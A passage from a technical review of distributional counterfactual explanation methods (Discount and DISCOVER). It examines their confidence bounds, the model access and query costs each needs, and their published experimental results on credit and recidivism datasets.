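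Both solvers could also save every acceptable population they visit. A search often passes through populations that don't minimise Q for any η, so it may find B on the way from A to C. DISCOVER, as Gu and colleagues describe it, runs the acceptance check only on the last population.

### From a sample to a bound

The bounds adapt a method from Manole, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2019), in *Minimax Confidence Intervals for the Sliced Wasserstein Distance*. For the output distance it works as follows:

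1. Take the model's outputs on n rows and find the fraction of them at or below each value. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits how far these fractions can be from the true ones. With probability at least 1 − α/2, none is off by more than β = √(log(4/α) / (2n)).
2. Turn this into a band for the quantiles. The true quantile at level u lies between the sample quantiles at levels u − β and u + β.
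3. Do the same for the target, and find the largest gap D(u) that the two bands allow at each level. This is the larger of two differences: the upper end for the outputs minus the lower end for the target, and the upper end for the target minus the lower end for the outputs.
4. Square D(u) and average it over the levels from δ to 1 − δ, where δ is the fraction trimmed from each end.

With n = 50 and α = 0.1, β is 0.19, so the true median could lie anywhere between the sample's 31st and 69th percentiles.

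Suppose the outputs and the target both follow a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, and both samples are perfectly evenly spaced. The true distance is 0. The quantile at level u is u, so D(u) is 2β, or 0.38, at every level. The squared bound is 0.15, about seven times COLA's default output limit of 0.02.

In this example the bound equals 2 log(4/α)/n, so even with a perfect match, 369 rows are needed to bring it down to 0.02. The bound depends on how spread out the outputs are. If every output and every target is 0.9, all the quantiles coincide and the bound is 0.

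The retailer chose its target, so the target need not be treated as a sample. If the target distribution is known exactly, only the outputs need a band. The largest gap in the uniform example is then β instead of 2β, and the squared bound falls from 0.15 to 0.037. This improvement has no downside and applies whenever the user specifies the target as a curve or a fixed value.

The input distance needs a band for each random direction, and all the bands must hold at once. The standard Bonferroni correction replaces the allowed error α with α/N in the formula for β, where N is the number of directions. With 50 rows and ten directions, β rises to 0.24.

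This makes the input bound very wide. Suppose the features are standardised and their weighted sums are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Even if the search changes nothing, D(u) is 1.3 at the median and larger everywhere else, so the squared bound is at least 1.7. COLA's default input limit is 0.4, so no population of 50 could pass.

Gu and colleagues report runs with 50 rows that do pass their check. Those runs must have used much looser limits, data with less spread or a narrower band. You et al. give DKW as one classic example of a band, and You's slides cite it as the source of the bound. COLA's documentation mentions trimming and the Bonferroni correction but not which band the software uses.

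The alternatives also have problems. Manole et al. describe a second band that adapts to the level u, but its formula gives no valid upper end until n reaches about 175. You et al. suggest the bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data. Manole et al. prove that the bootstrap works when the two distributions differ and the relevant projections have smooth enough distributions. Their proof excludes identical distributions, and a good counterfactual is close to that case because its outputs nearly match the target. The outputs of a tree ensemble also take only finitely many values, so they don't meet the smoothness condition.

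### A missing square

Theorem 3.2 of You et al. omits the squaring in step 4 and bounds the squared distance by the average of D(u) itself. Their proof describes squaring the gap before averaging it, but the formula printed there is also unsquared. Gu and colleagues reprint the unsquared version. Manole et al. raise the gap to the same power as the distance, which here means squaring it, and You's slides also apply the bound to the squared gap. The missing square is almost certainly a misprint, but it matters to anyone who implements the formula as printed.

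If the outputs are probabilities, D(u) is at most 1, so it is at least as large as its square. The printed formula is then too conservative. In the uniform example it gives 0.38 instead of 0.15, and a search that uses it may reject good populations.

With larger units the error is dangerous. Suppose a model predicts spending in pounds, its outputs are spread evenly over a range of £50, and every output is £10 below its target. The true squared distance is 100. With 50 rows, D(u) is 10 + 0.38 × 50, or about 29. Under the printed formula, this population would pass an output limit of 50, although the true squared distance is twice that. The correct bound is about 850. The same can happen on the input side, where gaps larger than 1 are common even with standardised features.

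COLA's documentation squares the gap in its formula for the trimmed distance, but it doesn't print the formula for the bound.

### How much confidence the check gives

You et al. state that each bound holds with probability 1 − α/2, which is 95% when α = 0.1. If so, each may fail 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 10%. The union bound therefore guarantees only that both hold together with probability at least 1 − α, or 90%. Gu and colleagues state that both constraints hold jointly with probability 1 − α/2, which doesn't follow.

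The printed value of β gives an even weaker guarantee. With it, each band holds with probability 95%, but a distance depends on two bands, one for each distribution, so Manole et al. claim only 1 − α, or 90%, for the distance. You et al. arrive at 95% by counting only the errors at the upper ends of the two bands, although D(u) also uses the lower ends. With two distances at 90% each, the guarantee for the pair falls to 80%.

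A slightly larger β fixes this. For the uniform example with 50 rows, the output side would need:

| Guarantee | β | Squared bound |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for the output distance | 0.192 | 0.148 |
| 95% for the output distance | 0.209 | 0.175 |
| 95% for both distances together | 0.225 | 0.203 |

Trimming also limits what the bound covers. For data without a known range, Manole et al. require δ to be larger than β, because otherwise the band needs quantiles below the 0th or above the 100th percentile. With 50 rows, an analyst has to trim more than 19% from each end of the output distribution and, with ten directions, more than 24% from each end on the input side. COLA's default of 15% is enough for the outputs only with at least 82 rows.

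The result bounds only the trimmed distance, although You et al. present it as a bound on the full distance. Suppose the target is 0.5 for all 50 customers, but only 48 have an output of 0.5 and the other two have an output of 0. The output distance is 0.01. With δ = 0.25, the lowest level the band uses is about 0.06, and the two customers at 0 make up only the bottom 0.04. The bound is therefore 0, because it leaves out the only two customers who are off target.

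Trimming is unnecessary if the outputs have a known range. A classifier's score must lie between 0 and 1, so the analyst can use 0 and 1 as the band's limits wherever it would otherwise be unbounded. In the uniform example, this covers the full distribution and even lowers the bound from 0.15 to 0.12.

The input bound also applies only to the average over the directions the search drew, while the sliced distance is an average over all directions. Manole et al. prove that the guarantee extends to the sliced distance as the number of directions goes to infinity, and You et al. acknowledge in a footnote that a finite number requires a larger bound. With ten directions, the correction may not be small.

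### Checking rows that the search has already optimised

The DKW inequality assumes that the rows are independent draws from one distribution. The edited rows violate this assumption, even if the factual rows satisfy it, because the search chose each edit to bring the whole set closer to the target. The best edit for one customer therefore depended on the other customers' rows.

(The edited and factual tables also have many rows in common. This does no harm, because the union bound doesn't need the two tables to be independent of each other. It needs each band to be valid, which requires independence within each table.)

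Choosing among many populations adds to the problem. If 20 populations should all fail the check, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A run of DISCOVER compares many more than 20 candidates. It runs the formal check only at the end, but throughout the run it selects for small distances on the same rows that the check uses.

It is also unclear what larger population the edited rows represent. If the explanation concerns only these 50 customers, both distances are exact and need no bounds. If it concerns all the retailer's customers, it needs a rule for what would change for a customer outside the sample. Discount and DISCOVER don't provide this rule, since they return only a list of edited rows.

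Small edits are likely to transfer badly to new customers. In the earlier tree with a single split at a discount of 0.5, the search would tend to move a customer just past the threshold, from 0.3 to 0.51. A new customer at 0.28 who gets the same rise of 0.21 ends up at 0.49, and the prediction doesn't change. Checking the original 50 rows wouldn't reveal this problem, because the search placed each of them on the right side of the threshold.

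Testing the explanation on fresh data requires a reusable map, a function that takes any customer's data and returns the edited version. With such a map, the analyst could run the search on one set of customers, apply the resulting change to a new set and compute the bounds there. The DKW argument would hold because the new rows would be independent of the search.

Valero-Leal, Bischl and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal transport group counterfactual explanations*, learn such a map. In its simplest form, the map multiplies each feature by one number and adds another. With 20 features it has 40 parameters, whereas a table of 50 edited rows has 1,000 values. They choose the map that moves the group as little as possible, and they limit how much it stretches or squeezes the distances between people so that the group can't collapse onto a single point. The map also applies to new members of the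 group without another search, and they report that it generalises accurately.

Valero-Leal and colleagues supply the kind of map that a fresh-data check needs, but they require only that each person's score for the wanted class exceed a threshold. They set no target for the distribution of scores, so an output far above its matched target would still pass, as it would with CERBO's guaranteed minimum scores.

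One could combine the two ideas by minimising Q over the parameters of a map instead of over the rows. Discount would need only one more application of the chain rule, and DISCOVER could propose changes to the parameters. In the four-customer example, the rule "raise every discount by 0.25" gives an output distance of 0.0125 and an input distance of 0.028. Editing each row separately reached the target exactly, with an input distance of 0.031. The rule is less accurate, but the retailer can apply it to anyone.

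A map would also narrow the bounds. Applying it to a new customer takes one run of the model and no search, so the analyst could search with 50 rows and check the result on 1,000. In the uniform example, the squared bound would fall from 0.15 to 0.007. The analyst would have to choose the map before looking at the new data, since adjusting it after a failed check would bring back the original problem.

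An analyst with a table of edited rows could turn it into a crude map by giving each new customer the same change as the most similar customer in the original sample. Some of these changes would fall short of a threshold, as in the example above, but the check on fresh data would count those failures.

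## Model access and the cost of each search

Checking a finished explanation takes one run of the model per row, but finding it can take tens of thousands. Some search methods also require access to the model's internals. The choice of method therefore depends on what access the model's owner allows and how much time or money each query takes.

### Five levels of access

Each level in this table usually includes the ones above it.

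| Access | What the analyst can get | Methods it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Logged decisions | Past inputs and outputs | A copy of the model, with no way to test it on edited rows |
| Labels on request | A yes or no for any chosen row | DISCOVER, reinforcement learning, a copy that the analyst can test |
| Scores on request | A number for any chosen row | Gradients estimated from queries |
| Gradients | The slope of the score for each feature | Discount |
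| Full weights | The whole model | Smoothed splits, CERBO, logical encodings |

An analyst who has only a log of past inputs and outputs can't find out how the model would treat an invented customer, but could build the edited population from logged customers. The input distance ignores which customer holds which row, so the analyst could pick 50 logged rows whose outputs fit the target and whose inputs, as a set, stay close to the factual sample. DISCOVER could do this by replacing rows with logged ones instead of editing them. Every row would then be realistic, but the search would fail if too few logged customers had the wanted outputs.

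Having access only to a model's labels limits the choice of target. When every output is 0 or 1, the output distance is the difference between two proportions. If the model approves 20 of 50 applicants and the target is 35 approvals, the distance is 0.3, regardless of which 20 are approved. No set of labels can match a target with values between 0 and 1, such as the Beta distribution in the German loans example.

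Scores allow graded targets, but rounding can distort an estimated gradient. Suppose a score rises by 0.2 per unit of a feature and the owner rounds it to two decimal places. Two probes 0.02 apart differ by 0.004 before rounding, so the estimated slope is either 0 or 0.5. DISCOVER is less sensitive to rounding, which changes each output, and therefore the square root of the output distance, by at most 0.005.

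An owner could supply gradients without releasing the weights, but gradients reveal a lot about a simple model. If the score is linear, one gradient contains every feature's weight. Refusing gradients offers little protection in that case, because 21 score queries are enough to work out a linear model with 20 features.

Discount needs a gradient, and an XGBoost model has none. Even a bank's own analysts, with full access to the model, would have to smooth it or make a differentiable copy before running Discount.

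### What "black box" means

You, Cao and colleagues call the model a black box in their problem statement, even though their solver differentiates through it. This is consistent if "black box" means a model that people find hard to understand. Wachter and colleagues, who also searched with gradients, used the term in a similar way.

Auditors often use "black box" to mean a system that they can query but not inspect. Discount doesn't work on a black box in this sense. *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (2021), a proposed auditing framework, defines the term more strictly, as no access to the model or its training data.

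Even full access to a neural network may not be enough for gradient-based search, because preprocessing can block the gradient. One workaround is to search over the columns the network receives after preprocessing. This works for standardised income, because each standardised value corresponds to one income in pounds. It doesn't work for age bands, which raise the same rounding problem as other categories.

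Rules outside the network cause a worse problem. Suppose a lender rejects everyone under 21 before calculating a score. For a 20-year-old, the network's gradient might point towards a higher income, but no income would change the decision. This would show up as soon as DISCOVER queried the whole system, but Discount could report success based on the network alone.

### Requirements besides the model

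Both solvers run the model on invented people. This is easy in a test environment but harder through a live application form, where submitting an invented person's data could count as a false application. Both solvers also need a factual sample, a target distribution and limits on the two distances. The factual sample may be the hardest requirement for an outsider to meet, because it consists of real people's records.

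DISCOVER also needs a range for each numerical feature and a list of permitted categories. An analyst could take these from the factual sample, but 50 rows may omit valid values, and the search would then never propose them. Discount can run without ranges, but it needs the means and standard deviations that the model's preprocessing uses.

### Work per step

Take a sample of 50 rows with 20 features, and let DISCOVER edit three rows in each of 20 candidates. The model then has to run this many times per step:

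| Search | Model runs per step |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 50 forward and 50 backward |
| One-sided finite differences | 1,050 |
| DISCOVER, reusing unchanged outputs | 60 |
| DISCOVER, running every row again | 1,000 |

A forward pass computes a row's output, and a backward pass computes the gradient of that output with respect to all 20 features at once. In a network of ordinary dense layers, the two passes take about the same amount of compute. Gradient descent would need 50 forward and 50 backward passes whether there were 20 features or 200.

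One-sided finite differences change each feature once and compare the result with the row's current output, which takes 21 queries per row. The two-sided version described earlier would take 2,050 queries in total. Either way, the number of queries grows with the number of features.

DISCOVER changes only three rows per candidate, so 20 candidates require 3 × 20 = 60 new outputs if it stores the outputs for the other 47 rows. An implementation that runs all 50 rows for every candidate makes nearly 17 times as many queries without gaining any information. Reusing stored outputs is safe only if the model always gives the same row the same score. If the owner updates the model during the search, the stored outputs become wrong, so the analyst should occasionally query a few old rows again to check for changes.

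The number of steps matters as much as the computation each one takes. In the heart-disease run described earlier, Discount settled within about 150 steps. For 50 rows, that would take 7,500 forward and 7,500 backward passes. Finite differences would need 157,500 queries for the same number of steps.

In 150 steps, DISCOVER would make only 9,000 candidate queries, but it would make at most 450 row edits, compared with 7,500 for Discount. If each of the 50 rows needs ten successful edits, DISCOVER needs at least 167 steps at three rows per step. If only one step in five succeeds, it needs about 830 steps and 50,000 queries.

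DISCOVER is likely to need more steps than gradient-based search, as a calculation for smooth models shows. If it edits 24 values (eight features in each of three rows) in a random direction with the best possible step length, the edit achieves on average only 1/24, or about 4%, of the improvement guaranteed by a gradient step on the same values. The best of 20 such candidates achieves about 15%. DISCOVER draws its step lengths at random, so it would usually do worse.

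That best-of-20 search takes 60 queries, while the gradient step takes three forward and three backward passes. Discount therefore has a large computational advantage on a smooth model with an available gradient. This comparison covers only small steps, so it leaves out DISCOVER's ability to jump over a rise in Q. It also doesn't apply to tree ensembles, where the gradient step achieves nothing.

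### Running time

Gu and colleagues give DISCOVER's total cost, when it recalculates everything, as proportional to

T · (M + 1) · [ N(nd + n log n) + n·C + n log n ].

T is the number of iterations, and M is the number of candidates in each, with one more for the unchanged population. N is the number of random directions, and C is the computation needed to run the model on one row. Inside the brackets, N·n·d is the computation needed to project the rows onto the directions, and the two log terms are for sorting the projections and the outputs.

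Reusing earlier results replaces nd with kd and n·C with k·C, where k is the row budget. With 50 rows, 20 features, ten directions and a budget of three, projecting a candidate takes 600 multiplications instead of 10,000. Sorting the projections still takes about 2,800 comparisons, so it becomes the largest computation apart from running the model. Gu and colleagues point out that a data structure that keeps the values in order can reduce the sorting work too, because only three rows change.

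They also timed DISCOVER on COMPAS with a LightGBM model, averaging five runs for each setting:

| Rows | 25 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 34.8 | 61.5 | 146.1 | 322.3 | 499.3 |

| Trials | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 25.8 | 28.8 | 35.3 | 48.4 | 74.4 |

The time grows faster with sample size than the formula predicts. Going from 100 rows to 200 should multiply the time by at most 2.3, but the measured factor is 3.4. This may be because the code stores each transport plan as a full table of row pairs, which quadruples in size when the number of rows doubles.

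The number of trials affects the running time less than expected. "Trials" probably means candidates per iteration, although the results table labels them T, the formula's symbol for iterations. The times closely fit a straight line of about 22.6 seconds plus 0.65 seconds per trial, so at 20 trials the fixed part is nearly two-thirds of the total. Increasing the row budget from 1 to 10 added only 17% to the time, so running LightGBM on a few more rows apparently took little extra time.

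These timings are only a rough guide. A sample of 50 took 61.5 seconds in the first set of runs, but the runs that varied the other settings took about 35 seconds when those settings were at their usual values. The faster runs may have used fewer rows or a different configuration. Gu and colleagues don't state the hardware or the number of iterations.

You et al. report that Discount took 125 to 433 seconds on COMPAS and 244 to 632 seconds on HELOC. In the same experiments, AReS and GLOBE took 4 to 14 seconds, while DiCE took from 503 seconds to about two hours.

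The reported runs don't establish that DISCOVER is faster than Discount. Gu and colleagues timed only LightGBM, while You and colleagues ran neural networks and support vector machines on 20-core nodes of a computing cluster. The two sets of runs may also differ in sample size, stopping rule and strictness of limits. A fair test would use the same differentiable model, factual sample, limits and computer, and measure how long each solver takes to find its first acceptable population.

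### How many tabular models lack useful gradients

Benchmarks of tabular models compare accuracy, so they give only indirect evidence about which models companies use. The ranking has also changed quickly. When Erickson, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2025) launched the *TabArena* benchmark, gradient-boosted trees were still competitive, but neural networks had caught up when given more time and combined into ensembles, and tabular foundation models did best on small datasets.

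A tabular foundation model is a neural network that its developers train in advance on many tables. It takes a new dataset's labelled rows as context and predicts the remaining rows without further training. By June 2026, such models led the TabArena ranking, as reproduced in Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*:

| Model | Type | Elo rating | Useful gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon 1.5 | Automated ensemble | 1695 | Depends on its members |
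| TabPFN-3 | Foundation model | 1673 | Probably |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1513 | Yes |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1433 | No |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1417 | No |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1375 | No |

Elo ratings summarise head-to-head results, and the 240-point gap between TabPFN-3 and LightGBM corresponds to odds of about 4 to 1. The gradient column is based on each model's design, not on the benchmark. In September, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs' report on its next model, described all of the TabArena top ten as foundation models or automated systems.

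*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) similarly reports that TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting loan defaults. Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* cites a benchmark of 189 classification tasks on which recent foundation models had a win rate of about 83%.

Trees have kept an advantage on harder data. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models on 142 datasets. Conventional models, including trees and neural networks, led on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on tests with new groups, such as patients from a hospital not in the training data. Prior Labs employs some of the study's researchers, so the result runs against its commercial interest. The company reports that TabPFN-3.5 narrows these gaps, but tuned neural networks remain ahead on large tables.

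Gu and colleagues' argument that trees are hard to outperform is therefore weaker than it was, but there are stronger practical reasons to support them. Trees need little computation and run on ordinary processors, and a lender with a working model has little reason to replace it as soon as a better one appears. The TabPFN-3.5 licence also forbids commercial use of the downloadable weights without a separate agreement. Tree ensembles are thus likely to remain common in deployed systems, though these sources don't establish their share.

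A foundation model's gradient may also be incomplete. TabPFN-3.5 receives each number both as a standardised value and as a rank among the training rows. The standardised value passes through smooth functions, so it has a gradient. The rank is a step function that rises only when the number passes a training value, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. If a rise in income moves a customer from the 30th percentile to the 60th, the rank changes by 0.3, but the gradient includes none of that change. Replacing the ranks with a smooth curve would restore the missing part but would slightly alter the model.

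Prior Labs has dropped several of the data transformations that earlier versions of TabPFN applied before the network. TabPFN's open-source package has had a setting that passes gradients back to the classifier's inputs, but the regression model has not supported it. Customers who use the more accurate TabPFN-3.5-Thinking through Prior Labs' online service send rows and receive predictions, so they would probably have to treat the model as a black box, even though it is a neural network.

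Mixed ensembles can also give Discount a misleading gradient. If a system averages a neural network and a tree ensemble, the trees contribute nothing to the gradient, so it is half the network's. Discount would run without an error message, but its search direction would not account for the trees.

### What outsiders can get

Auditors often get less access than a gradient search needs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall, Chan et al., 2024) reports that recent audits of leading AI systems relied mainly on sending queries and observing outputs. It argues that auditors learn substantially more from weights, gradients, and documents such as training records. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats query access as the minimum auditors should have, partly because query results reflect how the system behaves in practice.

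These are general arguments about AI audits, not a survey of credit or insurance models. If auditors of tabular models get similar query access, they could run DISCOVER but not Discount. For a graded target they would also need scores, and query access may provide only labels.

Alternatively, the owner could run the search and give the auditor the edited rows. With a sample of 50 rows, the auditor could check the output distance with 50 queries and the input distance with none. These checks wouldn't show whether a smaller change would have worked. The owner could also pick the most flattering of several equally good populations, for example one that leaves everyone's race unchanged.

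People affected by a decision usually know only their own data and their own result, which is too little for a search over a population. Wachter and colleagues avoid this problem by asking the lender to provide the explanation. Otherwise, people would have to pool their records or find public ones. ProPublica's journalists, for example, obtained COMPAS scores through a public records request. Lei You and colleagues trained their own models on that data, so their counterfactuals describe those models and not the commercial COMPAS tool.

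### Rate limits and query fees

Queries run quickly on a local computer. Codesota lists prediction times per 1,000 rows of 2.64 seconds for a tuned LightGBM ensemble and 0.58 seconds for TabPFN-3 on a graphics processor. At those rates, the 50,000 queries in the earlier DISCOVER example would take about two minutes with LightGBM and half a minute with TabPFN-3.

A remote service can make the same search impractical. Suppose an owner allows 1,000 rows a day and charges a penny for each:

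| Search | Queries | Days | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISCOVER, 830 steps, reusing outputs | about 50,000 | 50 | £500 |
| DISCOVER, 830 steps, running every row again | about 830,000 | 830 | £8,300 |
| Finite differences, 150 steps | 157,500 | 158 | £1,575 |

The analyst could reduce the number of queries DISCOVER makes by training a copy of the model on the queries made so far. At each step, the copy would rank the 20 candidates, and the analyst would query the real model only on the top two. This takes six queries per step instead of 60, or about 5,000 over 830 steps. The final choice would still use the real model's outputs, so Q couldn't rise at a fixed η, even with a poor copy. But a poor copy would waste steps by discarding good candidates.

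If the owner limits requests instead of rows, finite differences have the advantage. All 1,050 rows of a step can go in one request, so 150 steps take 150 requests. DISCOVER needs about 830, because each step depends on the results of the one before. It could test more candidates per step, but the best of 200 random edits is usually much less than ten times better than the best of 20.

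## What the experiments show

Discount and DISCOVER did better than most earlier methods at changing a population's outputs without moving its inputs far. The experiments don't establish which is better on models where both can run.

### Datasets and baselines

The numerical comparisons use three public datasets: the HELOC home-equity credit records, the COMPAS reoffending records and German Credit, which contains 1,000 bank loans labelled as good or bad risks.

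Five earlier methods serve as baselines:

- DiCE searches for counterfactuals for each row separately and favours variety among them.
- AReS produces if-then rules that recommend changes for subgroups.
- GLOBE picks one direction of change for a whole group and lets each row move a different distance along it.
- NICE builds a counterfactual for a row by copying values from a similar real row with the other label.
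- MAPOCAM uses branch and bound to find changes to a row that no alternative beats on every cost.

None of them minimises Q, the weighted sum of the input and output distances.

### Discount against earlier methods

You et al. tested Discount on HELOC and COMPAS with three kinds of model. Every row started with the label 0 and had a target of 1. Coverage is the share of rows that the model labels 1 after editing. Each cell below gives the coverage, followed by the input distance.

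| Dataset and model | Discount | DiCE | GLOBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, neural network | 0.981, 0.202 | 0.796, 0.324 | 0.962, 8.521 |
| HELOC, RBF network | 0.962, 0.563 | 0.174, 0.330 | 0.038, 2.899 |
| HELOC, support vector machine | 1.000, 0.342 | 1.000, 0.514 | 1.000, 13.72 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.976, 0.130 | 0.939, 0.406 | 1.000, 8.007 |
| COMPAS, RBF network | 0.912, 0.441 | 0.001, 0.269 | 0.690, 0.333 |
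| COMPAS, support vector machine | 0.983, 0.141 | 0.974, 0.230 | 1.000, 30.75 |

AReS's coverage never exceeded 0.184. With the neural networks and support vector machines, Discount always matched or exceeded DiCE's coverage with a smaller input distance. GLOBE changed nearly all the labels on those models, but only by moving the inputs very far. On COMPAS with the neural network, it changed the average time served by 1,729%.

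Discount did less well on the RBF networks, which add up many bump-shaped functions, each centred on a different point in the input space. On COMPAS, its coverage fell to 0.912 and its input distance was more than three times that for the other two models. The functions flatten out far from their centres, so weak gradients could be the cause, though the experiment doesn't test this. DiCE's coverage of 0.001 on the same model is harder to explain. You et al. also ran DiCE as a gradient method, and Discount found a usable gradient on this model, so DiCE's settings may have been unsuitable.

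The best evidence for treating the population as a whole is a table on diversity. Lei You and colleagues measured the average distance between pairs of edited rows. The HELOC data score 0.239. DiCE's edited rows scored 0.003 with the neural network and 0.001 with the support vector machine, so DiCE had moved almost everyone to the same place. Discount's scored 0.278 and 0.246. The five law students' exam scores bunched together in the same way, though less severely.

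You et al. treat a higher diversity score as better, but a population explanation should keep the spread close to the original. GLOBE did this slightly better than Discount, scoring 0.244 to Discount's 0.239, because it moves everyone in the same direction, which largely preserves the spread.

The ranking also depends on how the analyst measures change. You et al. report a cost, taken from AReS, that sorts each numerical feature into bins and penalises moves between them. On HELOC with the neural network, Discount, which doesn't try to minimise this cost, scored 22.87, compared with 18.41 for DiCE and 3.35 for GLOBE. GLOBE's low cost despite its very large input distance suggests that the bins add little or no extra penalty for extreme values.

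These tests have three limitations. The target was 1 for every row, so they don't measure how well Discount matches a target with a spread of values, which was the reason for introducing distributions. The examples with varied targets, such as the low-risk Beta distribution for German borrowers, appear only as plots. Because DiCE and Discount both followed gradients, the tests compare two objectives but don't show whether gradients are the best way to search.

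The results also have no error bars. You and colleagues marked these "Not Applicable" in their conference checklist because they considered the differences large enough to be evident. They averaged over ten runs, but the runs may have differed little. On HELOC, every coverage figure for Discount, GLOBE and AReS is a multiple of 1/52 (0.981 is 51/52, for example, and 0.058 is 3/52). Averages over ten different samples would rarely come out that way. The runs probably reused the same 52 rows and reached the same coverage each time. If so, they don't show how much the results would vary with other rows.

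### Discount against DISCOVER

Gu and colleagues ran both solvers on a support vector machine and a neural network, and averaged the results across the two models. The ranges are 80% confidence intervals.

| Dataset | Distance | Discount | DISCOVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Input | 0.093 ± 0.022 | 0.068 ± 0.025 |
| COMPAS | Output | 0.158 ± 0.030 | 0.147 ± 0.058 |
| HELOC | Input | 0.120 ± 0.141 | 0.014 ± 0.011 |
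| HELOC | Output | 0.138 ± 0.107 | 0.190 ± 0.025 |
| German Credit | Input | 0.021 ± 0.023 | 0.047 ± 0.125 |
| German Credit | Output | 0.521 ± 0.439 | 0.103 ± 0.092 |

DISCOVER had the lower average for both distances on COMPAS. On HELOC, DISCOVER changed the inputs much less, but Discount got closer to the target. On German Credit, Discount changed the inputs less, but DISCOVER got much closer to the target.

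When each solver achieves a lower value on one of the two distances, the better solver depends on the trade-off weight η. On HELOC, Discount has the lower Q only if η is above 0.67. On German Credit, it has the lower Q only if η is below 0.06, so DISCOVER would be the better choice for almost anyone who cares about the outputs.

The square root of the output distance gives the typical gap between an output and its matched target. On German Credit, this gap is about 0.72 for Discount and 0.32 for DISCOVER, a large difference for outputs between 0 and 1. On COMPAS, the gaps are nearly equal, at 0.40 and 0.38. Neither solver came very close to the target on any of the three datasets.

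All six pairs of intervals overlap, partly because each interval seems to be calculated from only two values, one per model. A standard 80% interval from two values extends 1.54 times the gap between them on either side of their mean, and the published widths fit this pattern. Calculated back from the intervals, Discount's output distances on German Credit were about 0.38 and 0.66, and DISCOVER's were about 0.07 and 0.13. DISCOVER was therefore probably closer to the target with both models. Two models are still too few to establish a general advantage, and 95% intervals would be about four times as wide.

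A second table by Gu and colleagues gives separate results for each model on COMPAS, and these make the comparison less clear:

| Method | Support vector machine: input, output | Neural network: input, output |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | 0.100, 0.167 | 0.064, 0.160 |
| DISCOVER | 0.076, 0.235 | 0.147, 0.099 |
| DiCE | 0.085, 0.244 | 0.104, 0.199 |
| NICE | 0.117, 0.261 | 0.156, 0.268 |
| MAPOCAM | 0.272, 0.172 | 0.281, 0.126 |

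DISCOVER and Discount minimise the same objective, but they struck different balances between keeping input changes small and getting close to the target outputs. With the support vector machine, DISCOVER changed the inputs less and Discount got closer to the target. With the neural network, the results were reversed.

The two tables also disagree. Averaging this one over the two models gives distances of 0.082 and 0.164 for Discount, and 0.112 and 0.167 for DISCOVER. Discount is better on both, although DISCOVER was better on both in the main table. The tables can't come from the same runs, because DISCOVER's input distance of 0.147 with the neural network alone would make the two-model average at least 0.074, above the 0.068 in the main table. DISCOVER's lead on COMPAS is therefore smaller than the variation between sets of runs.

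Among the search methods that need no gradient, DISCOVER did better than NICE on both distances with both models. It also beat MAPOCAM on both distances with the neural network, but with the support vector machine MAPOCAM got closer to the target by changing the inputs much more. Discount beat NICE on both distances with both models, and beat MAPOCAM on both distances with the support vector machine. Gu and colleagues say that DISCOVER had the lowest output distance of any method with the neural network, but GLOBE's was 0.000, though its input distance was 3.124.

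### Tree models

Discount can't run on tree ensembles in its current form, so its rows are blank in this part of the main table. Gu and colleagues averaged the other methods' results over a random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM. Each cell gives the input distance, then the output distance.

| Method | COMPAS | HELOC | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AReS | 0.017, 0.499 | 0.001, 0.518 | 0.003, 0.668 |
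| GLOBE | 0.354, 0.248 | 6.663, 0.114 | 0.030, 0.361 |
| DiCE | 0.067, 0.238 | 0.070, 0.232 | 0.012, 0.364 |
| DISCOVER | 0.059, 0.141 | 0.051, 0.160 | 0.012, 0.229 |

DISCOVER's most consistent result is that it got closer to the target than DiCE on all three datasets, without a larger input distance on any of them. On COMPAS, the 80% intervals for the two methods don't overlap for either distance, but they do on the other two datasets.

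On HELOC with tree models, GLOBE had a lower output distance (0.114) than DISCOVER (0.160), contrary to Gu and colleagues' statement that DISCOVER had the lowest in every tree setting. GLOBE's input distance there was 6.663, about 130 times DISCOVER's, so few analysts would prefer its answer, but the statement concerns only output distance. Gu and colleagues also state that DiCE's output distances are consistently higher than DISCOVER's, which is true for the tree models but not for the differentiable models on HELOC, where DiCE had 0.164 and DISCOVER 0.190.

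Neither the input distance nor the output distance is very informative alone. AReS, for example, had the smallest input distance on all three datasets because it changed the inputs very little, but its outputs stayed far from the target.

### Weaknesses in the design

The most important omission is a curve showing the lowest output distance each solver can reach for a given amount of input change. Each solver appears as a single point per setting, and its position depends on the limits, the settings and the stopping rule. If Discount and DISCOVER stop at different points on the same curve, each will have the lower value for one of the two distances even though they are equally good.

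Gu and colleagues' results suggest that these choices matter more than the choice of solver. In the main comparison on COMPAS, DISCOVER's output distance was 0.147 on the differentiable models and 0.141 on the trees. In the tests of its guidance field, also on COMPAS, the output distance was 0.028. The input distance rose from about 0.06 to 0.11, so DISCOVER cut the output distance to about a fifth by less than doubling the change to the inputs.

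Between experiments, DISCOVER's two distances sometimes both improve or both worsen, so a trade-off between them doesn't explain all of the variation. With a neural network on COMPAS, DISCOVER scored 0.147 and 0.099 in the comparison with NICE and MAPOCAM. When Gu and colleagues let it change only one feature per row in a separate test, it scored 0.113 and 0.031, which is better on both distances. With a support vector machine on German Credit, tests of the row budget gave 0.835 and 0.214 at best, which is worse on both distances than in the main table, where the averages imply at most 0.094 and 0.206 for this model. The runs may have used different rows, targets or limits. These differences between DISCOVER's own results are larger than the differences between DISCOVER and Discount in several of the comparisons.

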